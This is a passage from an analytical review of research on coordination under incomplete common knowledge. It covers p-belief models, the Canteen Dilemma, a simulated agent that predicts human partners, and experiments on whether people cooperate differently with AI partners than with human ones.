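With a prior of 0.5, matched p-belief predicts a rate of 0.5 in the private version, and its error on the rounded figures rises to 0.036. Iterated matching, whose private prediction can fall at higher levels of reasoning, has an error of only 0.018 at level 5. The rejected reading of the private version gives almost the same errors, 0.036 for matched p-belief and 0.017 for iterated matching at level 5. Either change would therefore rank iterated matching above matched p-belief. The case against strict maximizing is much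 stronger than the case for matched p-belief over iterated matching, because a rule that outputs only 0 or 1 cannot predict a rate of one half under any prior.

### A game in which people must work out the doubt themselves

A later experiment by Bolander and colleagues provides a rough test on new data. They had 802 people play the Canteen Dilemma, in which two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart and each sees only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, the best outcome is to meet in the canteen for coffee. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go to their offices. The heaviest penalty is for ending up in different places or for going to the canteen at 9:00 or later.

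Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that the colleague came at 8:40 or 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, but the colleague may have come at 8:50 and be unsure whether they both are. At 8:30 the doubt is one level deeper, and some doubt remains however early the players arrive. This has the same structure as the electronic mail game, with earlier arrival in place of further confirmations.

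The theorem behind common p-belief gives a value of 0.5 at every arrival time before 9:00, if the colleague is equally likely to have arrived earlier or later. The event that both arrived before 9:00 is 1/2-evident, because a player who arrives at 8:50 gives it a probability of one half. No smaller event is p-evident for a higher p, because any such event has a latest arrival time, and a player who arrives then thinks the colleague is as likely to have come later as earlier. Matched p-belief therefore predicts that people will choose the canteen half the time, whether they arrive at 8:10 or 8:50.

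The participants chose the canteen about half the time at 8:50 and about 90 per cent of the time at 8:40, and most chose it reliably at all earlier times. A much simpler rule comes closer to these choices, which is to match the probability that both people had arrived in time. Someone following it would choose the canteen half the time at 8:50 and always before that. This rule is iterated matching at level 0, which involves no reasoning about the partner's reasoning.

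Participants lost money by choosing the canteen with confidence. The 680 people recruited online began with a bonus of 10 dollars and kept 2.36 dollars on average. Two players who always went to their offices and said they were very certain would each have kept 9.80 dollars, but participants did not learn this strategy from experience. When Bolander and colleagues asked afterwards which arrival time would be early enough for the canteen to be safe, fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that there is no such time. When asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89 per cent said it was common knowledge that both players were in time, though some may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

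The game is an imperfect test of Krafft and colleagues' rules. In the coordinated attack game, the safe action has the same payoff whatever the partner does, but here a player who goes to the office while the colleague waits in the canteen gets the full penalty. Anyone who expects other people to choose the canteen at 8:40 therefore has a good reason to choose it too. Some participants may have understood the argument for the office but doubted that their partner did.

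Bolander and colleagues also note that the messenger in the earlier experiments told participants exactly what the partner did not know, while canteen players had to deduce it. Common p-belief may describe people fairly well when they are told about a gap in shared knowledge, but poorly when they have to find it themselves, as partners who have just met and have no agreed plan often will.

### What people infer from a public event

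These experiments reveal beliefs only through choices. Higher rates of coordination after a public announcement, such as one over the loudspeaker, do not prove that people have inferred beliefs about each other's beliefs. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) give the example of corals, which release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without thinking about what other corals know. They therefore asked people about these beliefs directly.

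The first study recruited 69 people online and excluded nine who failed a comprehension check. Each participant read three short stories, one for each of three kinds of information. In one story, a car crashes in front of a garden where Edward is working. In the public version, his neighbour Sally is with him and they both see it. In the asymmetrical version, Sally's roommate tells her by phone about the crash and that Edward saw it, but Edward does not know about the call. In the reciprocal version, the roommate then tells Edward about the call, so each knows that the other knows about the crash, but their knowledge of each other's knowledge stops there.

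Participants rated on a 100-point scale how certain they were that Edward held each of four beliefs. The simplest was that a crash had happened. The others added two, four and six levels of knowledge about knowledge, and were worded as several separate sentences to make them easier to follow. For the public event, average certainty was 87.7 for the crash itself and 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 for the deeper beliefs. Participants were much less willing to attribute the deeper beliefs when the information was not public.

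No one can follow a sentence with 18 levels of "he knows that she knows", so for that depth De Freitas and colleagues asked participants which of three commentators they agreed with. The first thought that the two characters shared the knowledge however many levels were added, the second thought that they did not, and the third did not know. After a public event, 63.3 per cent of participants agreed with the first commentator, as did 23.3 per cent in the asymmetrical version, where that answer was plainly wrong.

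The second study replaced the stories with cartoons, in case the wording had caused the difficulty. It recruited 59 people and excluded two. Participants watched two security guards, again called Sally and Edward, notice a student spilling coffee in a library. In the private version, the guards stood in different aisles, and neither knew that the other had seen the spill. In the reciprocal version, each also peered through the shelves and secretly saw the other watching the spill. A doubly reciprocal version added security footage from which each learned that the other had seen them watching. In the public version, the guards stood in full view of each other.

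After the public spill, 89.5 per cent agreed that the 18-level belief was justified, compared with 17.5 per cent after the private one. In the public version, certainty about beliefs of two, four and six levels was almost as high as certainty about the spill itself. In the private version, certainty about those beliefs was between 30.2 and 35.5, although the guards had no grounds for any of them.

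De Freitas and Pinker made a similar mistake themselves when they took asymmetrical information to justify two levels of belief, so the questions in the second study could not separate the private version from the reciprocal one. Huang noticed the error.

Both studies support the part of the p-belief account that seemed least plausible psychologically. Participants went from a single public event to beliefs of almost any depth, an inference that the theorem about evident events justifies. The ratings in the first study also suggest a shortcut of this kind. Certainty dropped from 87.7 to 76.2 and then almost stopped falling, whereas shrinking by the same proportion with every two levels would have taken it to about 66 and then 58. In the second study, a steady decline with depth explained hardly any of the variation in ratings.

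Other results are harder to reconcile with the account. Common p-belief assumes that full certainty about a public event holds at every level of nested belief, so any decline in certainty at higher levels means that people are losing track of something the theory treats as automatic. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of keeping nested beliefs in mind, which neither of the p-belief rules includes.

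The reciprocal stories also led people to attribute more deep belief than the asymmetrical ones did, even though neither justified it. If only the weakest level mattered, adding one more layer of knowledge above the gap should have made no difference, just as it did not affect choices in the secondary and tertiary versions of the butcher and baker story. The two findings may be compatible, because participants in the later studies were judging fictional characters and had nothing at stake. But together they do not show whether people respond to the weakest belief or to how much knowledge two people seem to share.

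Any agent that relies on the calculation can make unwarranted attributions. Krafft and colleagues' algorithm assumes that players draw the correct conclusions from what they have observed. Its value of 0.25 for the private version comes from the partner's prior belief about the price. A participant who takes the risk in that version may have a different reason, such as a vague feeling that the partner must know as well. The rule can predict roughly the right number of risk-takers in that version without describing how they think. Its prediction would then be wrong in a new situation that changed the prior but not the feeling.

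## The simulated test of an agent that uses the prediction

Krafft and colleagues gave their agent what they call a cognitive strategy. The agent predicts how often its partner will take the risk by assuming that the partner follows matched p-belief, the rule that best fitted the participants' choices. It then works out the average payoff of each of its own actions and takes the action with the higher average, rather than matching probabilities as it expects its partner to do.

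This is a second-order model, because a person's common p-belief value depends on what that person thinks the agent has heard. To test whether the model helps, Krafft and colleagues put the agent in place of the participant's partner in the four versions of the butcher and baker story. They had the agent play against the choices that participants had already made instead of recruiting new people.

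### When the agent takes the risk

Krafft and colleagues simplified the payoffs so that one number sets the risk. A successful joint action pays 1, playing safe pays p*, and a failed attempt pays nothing. In the notation of the coordinated attack game, (a, b, c, d) = (1, 0, p*, 0), and the risk threshold (c − b)/(a − b) is then p* itself. The agent takes the risk when

P(conditions are right and the partner takes the risk | what the agent has heard) > p*.

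The agent and the participant have usually heard different things. We can calculate the left-hand side for each version from the messenger model, with the messenger visiting Ann first and Ben second.

In the private version, the participant is Ann and the agent is Ben, who has heard nothing. The agent gives good conditions a probability of 0.25. If conditions are good, Ann has had no visit with probability 0.5, a short visit with probability 0.25, and a long visit with probability 0.25. Her value is 0.25 after no visit and 0.5 after a short one. It is also 0.25 after a long visit, because she would have learned from it that Ben was getting none. The average is 0.3125, and multiplying it by the 0.25 probability of good conditions gives about 0.08.

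In the secondary version, the agent plays Ann after a short visit. It knows that conditions are good but not whether the messenger will visit Ben. Ben's value is 0.25 without a visit and 0.5 with one, so the agent expects him to take the risk with probability 0.375. In the tertiary version, the agent plays Ben after a short visit and knows that Ann has had a visit too. Her value is 0.5 whichever kind of visit she had. After the loudspeaker announcement, the agent is certain that its partner will take the risk.

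Krafft and colleagues compared the cognitive strategy with two simpler rules. An agent with the "private heuristic" takes the risk whenever it knows that conditions are good. An agent with the "pair heuristic" takes it only if it knows that both players know this.

| Version | What the agent has heard | Cognitive strategy takes the risk if | Private heuristic | Pair heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
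| Private | Nothing | p* < 0.08 | Safe | Safe |
| Secondary | Conditions are good | p* < 0.375 | Risk | Safe |
| Tertiary | Conditions are good, and the partner knows | p* < 0.5 | Risk | Risk |
| Common | The loudspeaker announcement | p* < 1 | Risk | Risk |

The cognitive strategy therefore makes the same choices as the private heuristic when p* is between 0.08 and 0.375, and as the pair heuristic when p* is between 0.375 and 0.5. Above 0.5, it is more cautious than either heuristic and takes the risk only after a public announcement.

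### The score and the result

Krafft and colleagues scored each strategy by its total expected payoff over the four versions, minus what the agent would have earned by always playing safe. Conditions are actually good in all four versions, so an agent that takes the risk earns r on average, where r is the share of participants who also took it, and gives up the safe payoff p*. Each version in which the agent takes the risk adds r − p* to its score, and playing safe adds nothing.

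Thomas's rounded rates (0.15, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.85) are enough to reproduce the pattern.

| Risk threshold p* | Private heuristic | Pair heuristic | Cognitive strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.55 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | −1.00 | −0.55 | −0.10 |

Krafft and colleagues reported that the private heuristic did well at low risk and the pair heuristic at high risk. The cognitive strategy did well at both, and did worse than always playing safe only when the risk was very high. This is because an agent using the cognitive strategy takes the risk in fewer versions as p* rises. Above 0.5, it does so only in the loudspeaker version, in which most participants took the risk. On the rounded rates, it does worse than always playing safe once p* passes 0.85, because it expects everyone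 to take the risk after an announcement and only 85 per cent do. The private heuristic starts to do worse than always playing safe at about 0.62, and the pair heuristic at about 0.68.

Between 0.375 and 0.5, the private heuristic scores slightly more than the cognitive strategy, by up to 0.125. In the secondary version, the agent allows for the possibility that Ben has had no visit, but in the recorded data every participant in Ben's place had had one. The agent plans for every situation the messenger might create, while the score covers only four, all with good conditions. An agent that took the risk without having heard anything would face bad conditions three times out of four in the messenger model, but never in this test.

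### Whose payoff counts

The score includes only the agent's earnings, although ad hoc teamwork assumes a shared objective. In this game, if the agent is cautious, a partner who takes the risk alone gets nothing.

Suppose the person takes the risk with probability r and conditions are good. If the agent takes it too, the pair earns 2 when the person joins in and p* when the person plays safe. If the agent plays safe, the pair earns p* when the person takes the risk and 2p* when neither does. The difference in the pair's total is

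[2r + (1 − r)p*] − [rp* + 2(1 − r)p*] = 2r − p*.

An agent that cares about the pair's total should therefore take the risk when r is above half of p*, not p* itself. This can reverse the ranking of the three strategies. With p* at 0.7, the cognitive strategy scores highest on the agent's own payoff (0.15, against −0.05 for the pair heuristic and −0.25 for the private heuristic). On the pair's total, it gains the least over always playing safe (1.0, against 1.3 for the pair heuristic and 1.6 for the private heuristic).

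The fault is in the agent's goal, not its predictions. If it kept the same predictions but maximized the pair's total, it would take the risk in the secondary, tertiary and common versions at this risk level, and would also gain 1.6. But the published comparison shows which agent earns the most for itself, and that agent may not be the best partner for a person.

### Why recorded choices can stand in for a live partner here

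Replaying recorded choices without a live partner is a sound test in this game because each player chooses once, before seeing the other's choice. Replacing one player's decision with an agent's therefore cannot change what the other player did, and the payoff table gives exactly what the agent would have earned with each recorded player.

The main statistical uncertainty is sampling error. If each group had about 65 people, an observed rate of 85 per cent could reflect a true rate of roughly 76 to 94 per cent. The risk level at which the cognitive strategy starts to lose is uncertain by the same amount.

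Replay stops working once the person can respond to the agent. Suppose that in the secondary version, with p* at 0.7, the agent moves first and Ben can see what it does. Ben knows that conditions are good. If he sees the agent take the risk, he will earn 1 by joining in and 0.7 by playing safe, so he should join in, and the agent would then earn 1. Replay would put the agent's payoff at 0.5, because half of the participants took the risk when they could not see their partner's choice. A designer who relied on replay would conclude that the agent should play safe.

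A message has a similar effect, even if the choices remain simultaneous. If the agent can tell Ben that it knows the price, he is no longer in the same position as the participants who made the recorded choices. Krafft and colleagues list the lack of intentional communication as one of their study's main limitations, along with the simplicity of the task.

In a repeated game, the records also cover only the histories that human pairs produced. Each round has four possible combinations of choices, so five rounds have 1,024 possible histories. An agent that plays unlike a person will soon reach a history that nobody in the data faced. Testing then requires live people or a simulated partner that can react. For Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players take turns, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* supplies partner programs built from human games.

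### Whether the choices would stay the same at other payoffs

Krafft and colleagues took the participants' rates from a single set of payoffs, with a risk threshold p* of about 0.91. They then varied p* and assumed that people would choose as before. They thought this reasonable because participants in the two-player experiments had shown no sensitivity to payoffs.

That evidence covers only the payoffs that Thomas and colleagues tried, and the assumption is hard to believe at extreme payoffs. With p* at 0.01, playing safe pays a hundredth of what the joint action pays. A player would refuse the risk only if almost certain that the partner would not join in, yet under replay 85 per cent of participants still refuse in the private version and half in the secondary one.

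Other experiments suggest that payoffs do matter. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data from eight earlier experiments with a new one that varied the payoffs more systematically. All of them used the stag hunt, in which two players each choose between a rewarding joint action (stag) and a safer one (hare). The coordinated attack game is a stag hunt when both players know that conditions are good. People chose stag more often when it was risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for someone who thinks their partner is equally likely to choose either action. In the coordinated attack game, the risky action is risk-dominant when p* is below one half.

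Risk dominance left much of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The journal version of *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games* reports that part of that variation follows the size of stag's basin of attraction, the range of beliefs about the partner for which stag is the better choice. In the coordinated attack game with known conditions, that range has length 1 − p*, so the finding is direct evidence about the quantity Krafft and colleagues varied. But stag hunt players all know the payoffs, as players do after a loudspeaker announcement, so the results may not carry over to someone who has only heard from a messenger.

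If people do take the risk more often when p* is lower, the recorded rates are too low for most of the range in the simulation. Taking the risk would then have a higher expected payoff than in the replay, and the cognitive strategy would be too cautious at some values of p*. Suppose that 70 per cent of people took the risk in the secondary version when p* was 0.4. The agent would still play safe there, but it would miss a gain of 0.3 instead of 0.1, which an agent using the private heuristic would get.

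The replay could not have revealed this problem because it rests on the same assumption as the agent. Matched p-belief takes no account of payoffs, so the agent expects the same rates at every p*, and the replay also supplies the same rates at every p*.

At the experiment's original stakes, the agent would probably have lost slightly by following its model. With a threshold of 0.91, it takes the risk only after the loudspeaker announcement. If a partner joins in 85 per cent of the time, the risky action is worth 0.85 × 1.1 = 0.935, while playing safe pays 1. Even at the roughly 90 per cent given in the Association for Psychological Science account, the risky action would be worth only 0.99. All of the simulated gains therefore come from risk levels other than the one used to collect the data.

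An experimenter could replace the assumption with measurements. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring strategic uncertainty in coordination games*, measured people's certainty equivalents for three coordination games and a lottery. A certainty equivalent is the sure payment that someone considers as good as the gamble. If the experimenter measured it for each person in each version of the story, a replay could let each person switch from the risky action to the safe one at their own p*. In the published version, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) report that overall behaviour in one-shot coordination games is fairly predictable, although the standard equilibria do not describe it.

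### A different partner and the same data

The participants believed that they were playing with another person, so the replay reflects what they expected of that person. It can represent an interaction with an artificial agent only if people would expect the same of the agent. They might doubt that a program pays attention to a loudspeaker, or think it more reliable than a butcher, and either belief would change the rates. Only experiments that vary who the partner is can show whether people's expectations differ.

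The two players also had the same payoffs. *Compromise or Alternation*, a paper on coordination, reviews evidence that unequal payoffs change what players expect of each other as well as their incentives. A person may not think a program has anything to gain or lose, so they may not see the game as symmetrical even when the payoffs are equal.

Krafft and colleagues also scored the agent on the same four rates they had used to choose its model and settings, which usually makes a model look better than it is.

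Here, though, the fitted settings had little effect on the agent's score. The agent has heard nothing in the private version, so it makes the same choice under either reading of that version. With a prior of 0.5, the agent's thresholds would be 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Its score on the rounded rates, averaged over all values of p* from 0 to 1, would be 0.61, compared with 0.60 under the published prior.

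The score is so stable because the agent only has to choose between two actions. Predictions of 0.375 and 0.5 lead to different choices only if p* lies between them. An agent can therefore score well with rather inaccurate predictions, so a good score is weak evidence that the agent's model describes people correctly.

### The missing comparison

Neither of the two rival strategies uses p*, so each makes the same choices whatever the risk. The cognitive strategy differs from both in modelling the partner's expectations and in weighing the risk, so its advantage could come from either difference.

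A fairer comparison would be with an agent that weighs the risk without any theory of expectations. This agent would have a list of the four observed rates and take the risk whenever the rate for its situation is above p*. It could tell which rate applies because it has heard something different in each version. It would have only a first-order model, but no strategy could score higher, and it would never score lower than it would by playing safe.

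We can use the rounded rates to compare this agent with others that Krafft and colleagues did not test. One plans as the cognitive strategy does but expects its partner to follow iterated matching, the level-k rule that fit the data second best. With the published prior and k = 3, it takes the risk when p* is below about 0.03, 0.33, 0.59 and 1 in the four versions. Another follows a rule of thumb. If p* is below one half, it takes the risk whenever it knows that conditions are good. If p* is one half or higher, it takes the risk only after a public announcement.

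| Agent | Average score for p* from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Private heuristic | 0.35 |
| Pair heuristic | 0.35 |
| Planning with iterated matching | 0.58 |
| Cognitive strategy (matched p-belief) | 0.60 |
| Rule of thumb with a cut-off at one half | 0.60 |
| List of observed rates | 0.62 |

All four agents that weigh the risk do far better than the two that ignore it, and they differ little from one another. The agent that expects matched p-belief and the one that expects iterated matching make the same choices over about four fifths of the range. So the advantage over the published rivals comes almost entirely from responding to p*, and any reasonable estimate of how often people take the risk is enough.

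The list of rates has an unfair advantage because its entries are the answers to the test, and the cut-off in the rule of thumb is easy to choose once the rates are known. Even so, the comparison limits what we can conclude from the simulation. It shows that predictions from matched p-belief are accurate enough to be useful in this game, but not that an agent needs to represent beliefs about beliefs to get that benefit.

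Krafft and colleagues claimed only that modelling people in this way "may" improve coordination between humans and agents, and they used "may" in the abstract, the results and the discussion. A simulation that uses four recorded rates and an assumption about payoffs can support that limited claim.

A theory of expectations would be more useful where no list of rates exists. If the messenger became more likely to make long visits, or a notice board replaced the loudspeaker, an agent with matched p-belief could calculate a new prediction, while an agent with only a list would have to guess from the most similar entry. One could test this roughly with the existing data by hiding one rate and trying to predict it.

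If the tertiary rate is hidden, the model and copying the secondary rate both predict 0.5, which matches the observed rate. If the private rate is hidden, the model has no clear advantage. Its predictions for the other three rates are the same whether the prior is 0.25 or 0.5, so those rates give no reason to prefer 0.25. With a prior of 0.5, the model predicts a private rate of 0.5, as does copying the secondary rate, but the observed rate was 0.15. The theory clearly helps only when the common-knowledge rate is hidden. It predicts that everyone will take the risk, while copying the tertiary rate predicts that half will, and 85 per cent did.

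## Whether people treat an AI partner as they treat a person

Krafft and colleagues' 2016 simulation replayed choices that people had made with human partners. People may act differently towards an AI, either because they expect it to behave differently or because they care less about what it earns. Expectations matter whenever the best choice depends on what the partner does, while caring less should matter mainly when a player can gain at the partner's expense.

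### Games of shared interest

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment with 3,552 people. Of these, 2,905 played five two-player games, and the other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. In four of the six versions of the experiment, players knew whether the other participant or ChatGPT would decide, and chose separately for each case. Whenever ChatGPT decided, it did so on behalf of a real person, who received the payoff.

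| Game | Measure | Human decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Chose the joint action | 76% | 70% |
| Pure coordination | Chose the most popular of five options | 69% | 60% |
| Trust game | Sent money that the partner could keep or share | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Ultimatum game | Average offer out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

All five differences were statistically significant. In the stag hunt, two players who chose the joint action earned 8 each, and two who played safe earned 4 each. If they chose differently, the one who chose the joint action earned 1 and the other earned 5. A player who thinks the partner will choose the joint action with probability q should therefore choose it too when 8q + (1 − q) ≥ 5q + 4(1 − q), which means q ≥ 0.5. ChatGPT always chose the joint action, so participants who played safe because they feared ChatGPT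 would too were mistaken. In a later questionnaire, participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4).

In the coordination game, each player picked one of five planets. They earned 5 each if they matched and 2 each if they did not, so each had to guess which planet the other would find obvious. Any doubts about ChatGPT were justified in this game, because it rarely chose the most popular planet, and in the trust game, because it often returned little. People's lower expectations of a machine may be accurate in one game and wrong in another, but an agent has to predict them in both cases.

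Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, earlier ran a stag hunt with 205 people, each of whom faced either a person or an AI. The joint action paid 100 if it succeeded and nothing otherwise, while playing safe paid 50 whatever the partner did. This is the coordinated attack game with known good conditions and a threshold of 0.5. The joint action was chosen by 86 per cent of people with a human partner and 80 per cent with an AI. The difference was not significant, but it is the same six points that Dvorak and colleagues found with a much larger sample. With about 100 people in each group, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 4 points higher with an AI than with a person to 16 points lower.

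Participants in that stag hunt were about as likely to predict that an AI would join in (79 per cent) as that a person would (78 per cent). But among those who predicted that their partner would join in, 98 per cent joined in themselves when the partner was a person and 91 per cent when it was an AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute the gap to participants being less confident in their predictions about the AI. A yes-or-no prediction can miss this difference, although players have to compare their confidence with the risk threshold.

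The description of the AI may also have raised participants' expectations of it. Karpus and colleagues told participants that developers were designing the AI to reason much as people do. Dvorak and colleagues used ChatGPT as it was in January 2023, and people may expect more of later systems. But in their experiment, having used ChatGPT before did not significantly reduce the losses.

In the two remaining versions of Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, players did not know whether a person or ChatGPT would decide. They made similar choices to those they made with a person, even though they expected others to hand decisions to ChatGPT. Data on how people treat other people may therefore predict their behaviour well when they are unsure whether an agent is a person or an AI, and less well when they know it is an AI.

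People can also expect more of a machine than of a person. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), participants played a beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. Each step of reasoning about the others leads to a lower number, down to zero. The same participants chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against people, mainly because more of them chose zero. Those who chose zero cited the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, their tendency to cooperate. An agent with a level-k model fitted to games between people would therefore overestimate the numbers people choose against language models.

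The four versions of the butcher and baker story differ in what each player has heard about the conditions, and none of these experiments varied that. They measured whether people expect an AI to cooperate or reason well, but not whether people expect it to draw the right conclusion from a messenger's visit or a public announcement.

### Why exploitation need not harm coordination

Karpus and colleagues found much larger differences in games where one player could profit from the other's cooperation. In their trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or pass the decision to the second player, who chose either 70 points each or 100 for themselves and none for the first player. The equal split was chosen by 75 per cent of second players when the first player was human, but by only 34 per cent when it was an AI. Expectations cannot explain this difference, because the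 first player had already cooperated. First players, who had nobody to exploit, cooperated about as often with an AI (78 per cent) as with a person (74 per cent).

Cooperation also fell in the prisoner's dilemma, from 49 to 36 per cent, although participants did not expect significantly less cooperation from the AI. The payoffs show why this need not happen in a stag hunt:

| If the partner cooperates | Cooperating pays | Not cooperating pays |
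|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 70 | 100 |
| Stag hunt | 100 | 50 |

A selfish person gains 30 points by exploiting the AI's cooperation in the dilemma, but would lose 50 by refusing to cooperate with it in the stag hunt. The same holds in the coordinated attack game, so a selfish person who expects the AI to cooperate should cooperate too. Someone who wanted above all to beat the AI would still play safe in the stag hunt, since that wins by 50 to 0 against a cooperative partner, but few participants acted that way.

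Many joint tasks fall between these two cases. Karpus and colleagues also tested the game of Chicken, in which both players do badly if neither gives way, but each would rather the other did. In this game, 69 per cent of people gave way when playing with a person, compared with 56 per cent when playing with an AI. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road face a similar problem. Both want to avoid blocking each other, but if one is an agent that always gives way, people may push ahead of it more often than they would push ahead of a person.

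Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled results from 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024 and found a similar division. People were less generous and less morally engaged with artificial partners than with human ones, but behavioural trust, strategic choices in economic games and task performance did not differ significantly. Averages over such varied tasks do not rule out a fall of a few points in a particular game, which would be enough to change an agent's choice at some payoffs.

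### Countries and labels

People do not cooperate less with machines in every country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan in 2021 and compared the results with those of the earlier American participants. In the Japanese prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was almost the same with both kinds of partner (41 and 42 per cent). Among second players in the trust game, 56 per cent chose the equal split with an AI and 66 per cent with a person, but the difference was not significant. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who had done so, averaging 2.5 and 0.7 respectively on a scale from 0 to 6.

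People in the two countries may therefore differ in how they feel about exploiting a machine. Neither game was one of shared interest, so the results do not show whether Japanese and American participants would also differ in a stag hunt.

A partner's gender label can affect cooperation more than whether the partner is labelled human or AI. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), 402 people played a prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and given one of four gender labels. Participants cooperated 50.7 per cent of the time with humans and 47.8 per cent with AI, a difference that was not significant. With human and AI partners combined, they cooperated 58.6 per cent of the time with partners labelled female and 39.7 per cent with partners labelled male.

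The overall rates were close, but the reasons for not cooperating differed. Of the participants who defected against an AI, 41 per cent had predicted that it would cooperate, compared with 30 per cent of those who defected against a person. The rest expected defection. A designer could reassure people who expected defection by making the agent's cooperation more certain, but that would only make exploitation safer for people who expected cooperation.

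### Repeated games and groups

In a repeated game, people can respond to what their partner does as well as to the label and description, which are all they have in a single game. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told participants, truthfully or falsely, whether their partner was a bot. The bots were better than people at eliciting cooperation, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots.

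A recent experiment that included conversation had a different result. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2. Participants cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds when they could not chat with the AI, 84 per cent when they could chat before each repeated game, and 85 per cent when they could chat before every round. With chat before every round, cooperation was about 8 percentage points lower with a human partner than with the AI. The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it cannot show whether people would have cooperated less with a silent AI than with a silent person.

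Participants' strategies also differed between human and AI partners. With chat before every round, the most common strategy towards a person was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. It was the best fit for 40 per cent of participants playing with a person and for none playing with the AI. The most common strategy towards the AI was to cooperate whatever happened, at 40 per cent, compared with 15 per cent towards a person. Anwar and Georgalos warn that cooperation was too common for the data to separate these strategies cleanly. Still, a model that predicts the overall rate of cooperation correctly may be wrong about what a person will do after the agent makes a mistake.

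Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no sign that labelling a bot as human or AI affected how people cooperated in groups. Three people and the bot played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and could put any number into a common pot, which grew by half and was shared equally. The 236 participants contributed about the same under either label, and the analysis ruled out an average difference of more than 5 tokens. They gave more when the rest of the group had given more in the previous round.

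Participants saw only the group's total, however, so they could not tell what the bot had contributed. Whether it gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average also made no significant difference. If people barely respond to whether the bot contributes, there is little reason to expect them to respond to its label. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to groups with anonymous, combined feedback. A person working with a single agent, by contrast, can see exactly what it does.

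### Instructions to the person

People may also treat the same agent differently depending on how an experimenter describes the task. In Suriadinata and colleagues' 2021 tool-fetching experiment, one group of 15 learned only that they should walk to a workstation. A second group also learned that the fetcher had to infer their destination from their movements, and that the participants who finished in the fewest steps would get a bonus. A third group received the same information as the second and was also explicitly asked to make their destination clear as early as possible.

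Only the request had a detectable effect. The third group was more likely than the first to reveal its destination at the earliest opportunity (p = 0.01), but the second group was not (p = 0.92). Knowing what the agent did not know was apparently not enough to make people help it, although the bonus for short routes may have distracted them. An agent that models a person's beliefs about it also needs to predict whether the person will act on them, and a model fitted under one set of instructions may fail under another.

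### When a lower rate changes the agent's choice

How much a difference between human and AI partners matters to the agent depends on the risk threshold, p*. Suppose conditions are good, and a person joins in with probability r when the partner is human and r − δ when it is an AI. With the simplified payoffs of the 2016 simulation (1 for success, p* for playing safe, 0 for failure), the agent should take the risk when p* is below the person's probability of joining in. Its best choice therefore flips from risk to safety when

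r − δ < p* < r.

For any other p*, the agent should act as it would if people treated it as a person. The table shows what happens if Dvorak and colleagues' rate and the rounded rates from the butcher and baker story fall by six points, as in both stag hunts. The last column is for an agent that maximizes the pair's total payoff. That agent should take the risk when p* is less than twice the probability that the person joins in.

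| Situation | Chance of joining in, human to AI partner | Flips for own payoff | Flips for the pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.76 to 0.70 | p* from 0.70 to 0.76 | Never |
| Common knowledge | 0.85 to 0.79 | p* from 0.79 to 0.85 | Never |
| Secondary or tertiary | 0.50 to 0.44 | p* from 0.44 to 0.50 | p* from 0.88 to 1 |
| Private | 0.15 to 0.09 | p* from 0.09 to 0.15 | p* from 0.18 to 0.30 |

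An agent should choose the joint action at the 0.5 threshold used in both stag hunts, whether or not people treat it as a person. At the original 0.91 threshold in the butcher and baker experiment, an agent concerned with its own payoff should play safe in either case.

The fall may not be six points at every threshold, though. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that a person will join in and 89 per cent sure that an AI will. They should join in with both if p* is 0.5, but only with the person if p* is 0.91. A small loss of confidence can therefore change someone's choice at some thresholds, but both stag hunts used a threshold where this is unlikely.

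An agent would lose more by correcting for a fall measured in a different game than by ignoring the fall in the game it is playing. If a designer applied the 41-point fall among second players in the trust game to the stag hunt, the agent would expect people to join in 35 per cent of the time instead of 70. It would then play safe at a p* of 0.5 and give up an average gain of 0.2. An agent that assumed people would treat it as a person would never lose more than 0.06 by doing so.

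Most of the loss from a six-point fall comes from people joining in less often, which the agent cannot prevent by predicting them better. An agent that knows the true rates earns 0.62 more than it would by always playing safe, summed over the four versions of the story and averaged across p* from 0 to 1. A six-point fall in every version would cut that gain to 0.51, and using the old rates by mistake would lower it by less than another 0.01.

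## Agents that reason one level above their partner

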